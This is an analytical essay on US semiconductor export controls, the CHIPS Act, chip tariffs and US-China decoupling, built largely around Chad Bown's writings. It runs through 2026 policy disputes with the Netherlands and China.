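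The dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline is better evidence for this than the Toshiba case. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, usually one of his closest allies, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". According to Lind and Mastanduno, European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts, and the embargo barely affected the Soviet Union.

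Companies can also stop using American parts. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where American firms' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005 under strict export rules. The figures do not show how much of that fall the rules caused. American technology may also be harder to replace in a lithography machine than in a satellite, and ASML would have to replace it without losing its current customers.

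The Dutch have put up with American pressure for longer than the word "unsustainable" might suggest. They adopted controls in 2023 and tightened them several times, despite the cost to ASML, which earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025. Their patience now appears to be running out. In November 2026 the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). By then Congress was negotiating to attach the MATCH Act to its annual defence bill. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if the act passed he would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The European Commission and major EU governments have taken the Dutch side, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins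 EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026).

The Netherlands has kept its existing controls, so the dispute does not mean that American pressure has failed. ASML might obey a new American rule even if the Dutch government objected, rather than lose American parts. But the dispute shows that an ally that gives way once may resist the next demand, and Washington keeps making new demands because chip technology keeps changing. Bown's critics leave this out when they count 2023 as a success.

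*New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives practical reasons to doubt the 150-day deadline. China could retaliate against Europe. After the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, partly because of American pressure, Chinese countermeasures disrupted supply chains as far away as Honda's plants in Mexico. The US export control agency has also lost many of the specialists who negotiated earlier deals. The analysis goes too far in saying that Dutch and Japanese law forbids controls that Wassenaar members have not agreed on, because both countries adopted such controls in 2023. Its more modest point is that changing the law there takes time.

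Bown's alternative may not be available. Kevin Wolf, a guest on his podcast, and Emily Weinstein have called for a new version of COCOM among technologically advanced democracies. Lind and Mastanduno oppose the idea. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of COCOM members' trade, and the allies still quarrelled about it. China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, and the Netherlands faces no direct military threat from it. A formal organisation would force these countries to choose sides, and some might refuse. Lind and Mastanduno would keep the list of controlled goods short, so that allies have less to give up. Their advice fits the record better than either a deadline or a new COCOM, since the Dutch have kept blocking exports of EUV machines to China but resisted as Washington's demands grew.

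### The security exception and China's complaint

World trade law generally forbids bans and quotas on exports, though it lets most countries tax exports. The security exception, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, allows a government to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. Governments have long disagreed about whether anyone else may judge a government's use of the exception.

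For decades they mostly avoided the question. Bown's 2020 paper explains why a case would put the World Trade Organization (WTO) in a "lose-lose position". If its judges rejected a security claim, the losing country would accuse them of violating its sovereignty. If they accepted every claim, any government could break any trade rule by citing security. Bown expected broader American export controls to bring more of these cases and suggested that the trading system might need another way to settle them.

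China filed a WTO complaint against the October controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to decide questions of national security, and the complaint has led to no ruling. That same month, WTO panels found that the WTO's national security exception did not cover Trump's 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs, and the Biden administration rejected their findings. A final ruling on China's complaint was unlikely in any case, because the United States had blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019.

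Bown was right to worry, but his dilemma has mattered less than Washington's refusal to accept a judgment against it. A ruling for China would probably not have restored its supply of chips. The greater harm to the United States is that it now has a weaker legal argument when China restricts its own exports. In 2012 the United States, Japan and the European Union challenged Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, when China supplied 97 percent of these minerals. China can now defend such limits on security grounds, much as the United States defends its own.

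### How little Bown says about AI

AI is central to the case for acting quickly, but Bown treats it as one commercial technology among many. His 2020 paper opens with a new American control on AI software for satellite images. He then asks how wider controls would affect banks that use AI to detect fraud, Netflix's film recommendations and self-driving cars. His 2023 essay mentions missiles and drones but not AI. He says in the 2020 paper that assessing the security implications of individual technologies is not his task, which is a sensible limit for a trade economist.

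Bown can show that the delay is temporary and who loses sales because of it, but not how much the delay is worth. His argument needs that estimate because, on his own reasoning, the larger the danger, the more trade is worth giving up to prevent it. In the invented example, a ban that keeps six machines from a Chinese factory for two years costs an American company up to $50 million a year in sales. If a two-year delay in AI makes little military difference, the ban isn't worth the lost sales, and the United States should wait for its allies. If the delay makes a great difference, the ban may be worth imposing alone, even though the Japanese company will eventually fill the orders.

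## Do controls, tariffs and subsidies make the United States more secure?

Export controls limit what Chinese factories can make, but they don't help an American carmaker that cannot get chips. The 2021 chip shortage made this supply risk a political issue. In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which pays companies to build chip factories in the United States.

### What the CHIPS Act pays for

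According to Bown and Wang's *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (2024), the CHIPS Act provides $39 billion over five years for factories and $13 billion for research and training. The $52 billion total is close to the $49 billion of revenue that the Boston Consulting Group, in its 2020 study for the chipmakers' association, thought the government would have to replace if Chinese device makers stopped buying American chips.

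Companies can also claim a tax credit for what they spend on factories and equipment. The credit was originally 25 percent, and Trump has since raised it to 35 percent, as Lichtenberg reports. An advanced factory costs $20 billion or more. On a $20 billion factory, the original credit could be worth up to $5 billion, while the act normally caps grants at $3 billion per project. That may be why Bown told EconoFact in 2026 that the credit had been particularly useful in getting companies to build.

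Companies may not use the grants to benefit China, which matters to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix because all three have large factories there. The act also reserves $2 billion for older "legacy" chips, the kind used in cars and appliances, and up to $500 million to support packaging plants in friendly countries with lower wages.

The CHIPS Act uses subsidies to make chip production less geographically concentrated. Economists usually defend subsidies to an industry for nearly the opposite reason, that firms become more productive when they cluster together, as in Silicon Valley. TSMC made 92 percent of the world's most advanced chips and Samsung the other 8 percent, so an earthquake, an epidemic or a war in East Asia could cut off supply to almost everyone at once. A company choosing where to build a factory has little reason to consider the harm this would do to the rest of the economy.

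Spreading production out is therefore a form of insurance, but it raises costs. Bown and Wang cite a study of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 in which the cost of a chip fell 20 percent each time total output doubled. If a company split its production equally between two countries and nothing learned at one factory helped the other, each would have half the experience and its chips would cost 25 percent more. The real increase is probably smaller, since companies move engineers and methods between plants. Production in the United States can also be disrupted. In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas knocked out chip plants clustered around Austin and made the shortage worse.

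It is hard to say how many of the new factories were built because of the act. The Commerce Department did not announce its first award, $35 million for a maker of fighter jet chips, until December 2023, after several companies had been building for some time. They said they were counting on federal money, so the act may have influenced them, but tariffs and export controls were also changing their plans in those years.

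### Who buys the chips?

Bown and his co-author Soumaya Keynes now think the act did too little to secure demand for the chips. "They didn't force anyone else to actually buy the chips," Keynes told Lichtenberg, speaking of Intel. China did more to create customers when it built up its electric car industry, using local content rules and state purchasing. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when its military and space programmes bought about half of the integrated circuits that American firms made.

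Bown made the same criticism to EconoFact, saying that Nvidia and AMD still use TSMC even though Intel and Samsung can now also make leading-edge chips in the United States. But buying chips from TSMC's Arizona factory does make Nvidia less dependent on Taiwan, even if it still depends on one company. The act has done more to reduce dependence on Taiwan than dependence on TSMC.

### Why a tariff on chips misses most chips

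A tariff is one way to push buyers towards other suppliers. Keynes and Bown compare the broad tariffs of 2025 to party drugs, which bring a quick high and then a crash. But they say a carefully measured tariff could work more like caffeine, getting companies to leave a risky supplier sooner.

In May 2024 the Biden administration decided to raise the Section 301 duty on Chinese chips from 25 to 50 percent, starting in January 2025. It was worried mainly about legacy chips, because state-supported Chinese factories were rapidly adding capacity to make them. Bown was in government then, and no public comment of his on the decision stands out. In an article published that autumn, he and Wang wrote only that Chinese investment in legacy chips "might require a further US policy response". They also traced some of that investment to the American export controls, since Chinese firms that cannot buy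 advanced machines can still expand in older chips. If they are right, the tariff was partly a response to a side effect of the controls.

The duty misses Chinese chips that arrive inside other products, because customs officers charge it on the product that crosses the border. An American factory that imports a $4 Chinese chip for a washing machine pays $2 in duty. A factory in Vietnam can put the same chip in the same machine, ship it to the United States and pay only the duty on Vietnamese washing machines, which is no higher if the chip is Chinese than if it is Japanese. The tariff therefore puts the American factory at a disadvantage and gives the Vietnamese factory no reason to change its supplier.

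Most chips go into electronics, and most electronics come from Asian assembly plants, so the gap is large. A duty on the chips inside finished goods would close it in principle, but importers would have to know where every chip came from. Keynes points out that companies often don't know this about their own supply chains.

The second Trump administration has imposed chip tariffs unevenly. In December 2025 it found that China's policies on legacy chips were unfair but set a new Section 301 duty at zero until June 2027. In January 2026 it put a 25 percent Section 232 duty on a narrow group of AI chips. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Such exemptions could create some of the demand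 that the CHIPS Act did not, depending on what counts as a commitment.

Tariffs on other goods can also offset some of the security gains. After the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs, the administration began rebuilding them under other laws. Kennedy and Reade (2026), in *Section 301 Tariffs and China*, argue that the new duties make it harder for the United States and its allies to act together on China. Bown, who shares this worry, told the economist Paul Krugman in 2026 that the hours Europe and Japan spend dealing with American tariffs take time away from finding suppliers outside China.

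### Has the United States decoupled from China?

Goods trade between the United States and China reached a record $690.6 billion in 2022, after four years of tariffs, and American imports made up $536.8 billion of it, according to ChinaFile's *U.S.-China Trade Stayed Robust in 2022. Will That Last?* But by December 2025, imports from China were nearly 44 percent lower than a year earlier, and the United States was buying more from Taiwan, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported.

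Bown examined US–China decoupling product by product in *How did Trump's 2025 trade war affect the decoupling of US–China supply chains?* (2026). American imports of smartphones, laptops, monitors and game consoles did not fall much overall in 2025, although new tariffs hit those made in China. Multinational companies had already set up production in India and Vietnam and bought more from there. Importers of clothing and shoes stayed with their existing suppliers. Bown suggests they did so because tariffs on other countries had also risen, so leaving China would have saved them too little.

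He also warns against treating every shift in trade as decoupling from China. Much of the growth in imports from Taiwan and Mexico came from equipment for AI data centres, which American companies would have wanted whatever happened to trade with China. China's share of imports can fall because Americans are buying less from China or because they are buying far more servers from Taiwan. Both happened in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research found that imports in the customs category that includes phones, televisions and chips rose 10 percent from a year earlier, while those from China fell 54 percent.

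American exporters also lost sales in the conflict. Goods exports to China fell 25.8 percent in 2025, and Bown estimated that China bought about $90 billion less that year than it would have without Trump's trade wars, according to the news report *Trump's tariff wars reshaped US-China trade*. The estimate depends on assumptions about what China would otherwise have bought, but the trade wars clearly reduced its purchases.

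Import figures also record where a product was last made, not where its parts came from. Suppose a $1,000 laptop contains $600 of Chinese parts and costs $50 to assemble. When assembly moves from China to Vietnam, recorded imports from China fall by $1,000, but Chinese companies and workers lose only $50. Bown's institute, PIIE (2026), reports that China's share of American imports fell by 7 percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but its share of the value added in those imports fell by only 2. Those figures stop before the large tariffs of 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

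Lichtenberg reports that Keynes and Bown argue that much of the US-China trade was rerouted through countries such as Vietnam and Mexico, and that some importers understated values on customs forms. *Trump actually started to decouple America from China*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, cites an estimate that goods merely passing through Vietnam account for at most 18 percent of China's lost exports. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Keynes distinguishes Chinese goods that travel through Vietnam from a case in which China sells to Vietnamese customers and Vietnam's own producers then sell to the United States. The second kind of rerouting leaves China's total exports intact, but the goods Americans receive need not contain anything Chinese.

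The value of trade is a poor measure of security. Chips are a small part of the cost of a car, as the St. Louis Fed (2024) notes, but a shortage of them still stopped car production. Moving laptop assembly to Vietnam cuts the value of US imports from China by billions of dollars, but it does not reduce US dependence on a cheap part that only China makes.

### China's restrictions

China has used several such parts and materials against the United States and its allies. After the Dutch government announced controls on chipmaking equipment in June 2023, China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It produced 98 percent of the world's gallium. On 3 December 2024, one day after Washington issued new chip controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States (Carnegie Endowment 2025).

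In April 2025, China answered Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, which carmakers need for electric motors. That autumn it blocked exports of Nexperia's chips after the Dutch government took control of the company. Nexperia makes simple, inexpensive chips. It produced many of them in Europe but sent most of those to China for packaging. Bown told The Wire China that the cut-off nearly shut down carmakers in the United States and around the world. He treats it as a warning of what could happen if China came to dominate legacy chips.

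Keynes thinks China learned from the first trade war that matching American tariffs gave it little leverage, because it buys less from the United States than it sells there. It then built the bureaucracy to restrict its own exports. American controls probably sped this up. The timing of China's 2023 and 2024 measures suggests they were responses to chip controls, while the rare earth licences of 2025 look like a response to tariffs. But Bown traces the strategy to Chinese policies of 2015 and 2020, when Xi Jinping said he wanted other countries to depend more on China's supply chains and China to depend less on theirs. If he is right, China would have had the power to cut off other countries even without American chip controls, though it might have had less reason to use it.

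### How fear makes both sides spend

In *How export restrictions threaten economic security*, Bown (2025) argues that fear of a cut-off explains much of the recent turn to tariffs and industrial policy. This fear can raise costs even when a cut-off is unlikely. In a hypothetical example, a carmaker builds 100,000 cars a year and can buy magnets from China for $10 a car or from a new Australian plant for $25. Buying from Australia costs $1.5 million more a year, but if a Chinese cut-off would cost the carmaker $100 million, the extra expense is worth paying once the yearly risk of a cut-off exceeds 1.5 percent.

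Few companies will keep paying more for magnets made outside China if their rivals buy the cheaper Chinese ones. So governments offer subsidies to get new plants built and tariffs to keep them in business, and they have to continue because Chinese magnets are still cheaper. Meanwhile China, afraid of losing access to American chips and tools, spends heavily to make its own, so each government is paying to produce what the other country already makes well.

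Bown concludes that countries that want to share supply chains must also promise to limit export restrictions against each other. This applies to the United States too. An ally has less reason to replace a Chinese supplier with an American one if it thinks the United States might cut off its supply in a later dispute.

### AI chips in December 2026

American policy on the most valuable chips has loosened since the October 2022 controls. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger version of a processor that Biden had banned, if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusing licences with case-by-case review. Nvidia must show that American customers have enough supply, ship China at most half the volume it ships in the United States, and have an independent laboratory in the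 United States test the chips. The testing also lets the government collect its share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the new 25 percent import duty applies to chips made in Taiwan when they enter the United States on their way to China.

Another rule, in November 2026, dealt with remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad without importing the chips. Traditional export controls apply to shipments of a product, so they can miss this use.

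Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. The H200 arrangement also revives the problem Bown identified in the ZTE case, because the government now earns money from a sale it had called dangerous.

Bown has not given a clear public verdict on these rules. When The Wire China asked him and Keynes whether chip controls were a waste of time, Keynes answered. She had found an argument by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, quite powerful. Huang argues that Chinese engineers who use Nvidia's chips help improve them by reporting problems, and that under a ban this help goes to Nvidia's Chinese rivals. But Keynes thinks a shortage of computing power is holding back China's AI companies now, and she has seen no evidence that the controls' side effects outweigh this. "Overall I'm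 more in favor of the export controls," she said.

### Is China replacing foreign chips?

Bown's best evidence on substitution comes from TechInsights, a firm that takes phones apart to see what is inside. Huawei, which is barred from buying Western chips, uses mostly Chinese ones. Oppo and Vivo can still buy Western chips and rely mainly on Western technology, even though Beijing has urged them to buy Chinese. The comparison suggests that losing access to Western chips made Huawei switch, while official encouragement did not make its competitors do so. It also suggests that Chinese chips were still the worse choice for a company that could buy either. Huawei had its own chip designers before the controls, though, so a different company might not have managed the switch.

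Bown and Wang describe how this could grow. Chinese firms that used to buy American chips now buy from Chinese suppliers, which gives those suppliers a chance to learn, much as the 1986 US deal with Japan made room for South Korea and Taiwan. Bown and Wang don't predict that China will catch up, and they think Chinese chipmakers may stay near their present size.

Selling chips to China may not prevent substitution either. In September 2025 the press reported that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China. If Beijing wants Chinese chipmakers to get the orders, it can refuse American chips whenever Chinese ones are good enough. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026 that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports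 to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

Substitution is a real drawback of the controls, but some of it would happen anyway, so it weakens the case for them less than it first appears to. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes a position close to Bown's. He thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and he would combine a few targeted restrictions with steady investment in American research. On this view, the value of a control depends largely on how the United States uses the delay.

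### Bown's proposal for a negotiated retreat

Bown (2026), in *Negotiating a win-win end to the lose-lose US-China trade war*, notes that the United States and China are already reducing their dependence on each other, without coordinating or even telling each other what they are doing. He proposes that they negotiate the process so that neither mistakes the other's steps for an attack and both avoid some of the cost.

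Bown adapts a method from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Under it, governments asked for lower duties on their exports and offered cuts of their own in return, until each side thought it was gaining about as much as it gave. Economists call this reciprocity. Neither country had to cut its duties first, exporters on both sides had a reason to support the deal, and if one government broke its promise, the other could withdraw concessions of similar value.

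In Bown's version, the two countries would trade reductions in market dominance. To take an invented example, China might stop undercutting new magnet plants abroad until its share of the market fell by ten percentage points, while the United States accepted a similar fall in its share of some chipmaking tools. The negotiators would have to decide how many points of the magnet market are worth a point of the tool market, which is much harder than comparing two tariff cuts.

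American supporters of tighter controls would dislike the bargain, because Washington could not restrict Chinese factories without dominance in chipmaking tools. In *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade and Technology?*, Kelly and Hirson raise a different problem. They think the truce that Trump and Xi reached in October 2025 depends on each country's ability to hurt the other. If so, an agreement that made both less vulnerable could also make both less careful. Bown's requirement of balance partly addresses this problem, because neither country would lose its leverage much faster than the other.

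Trust is the harder problem. Anyone can check a tariff on the day it changes, but market shares move over years, and Bown complains that China's subsidies are not transparent. Breaking the deal would also be difficult to punish, because a government can restore a tariff overnight but cannot take back know-how that a Chinese toolmaker has already learned. And by Bown's account, China's leaders want other countries to depend on China without China depending on anyone, so he would have to persuade them to give up an advantage they have spent a decade building.

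Keynes expects no grand bargain within five years. She points out that the first Trump administration gave China a list of requests about its subsidies, without success. A smaller agreement to share information might be easier to reach. Keynes recalls a hearing where an American committee asked experts whether a country that builds up stockpiles is preparing to attack. If Washington and Beijing told each other what they were storing and why, they would give up no market share, and each would have a little less reason to suspect the other of preparing an attack.
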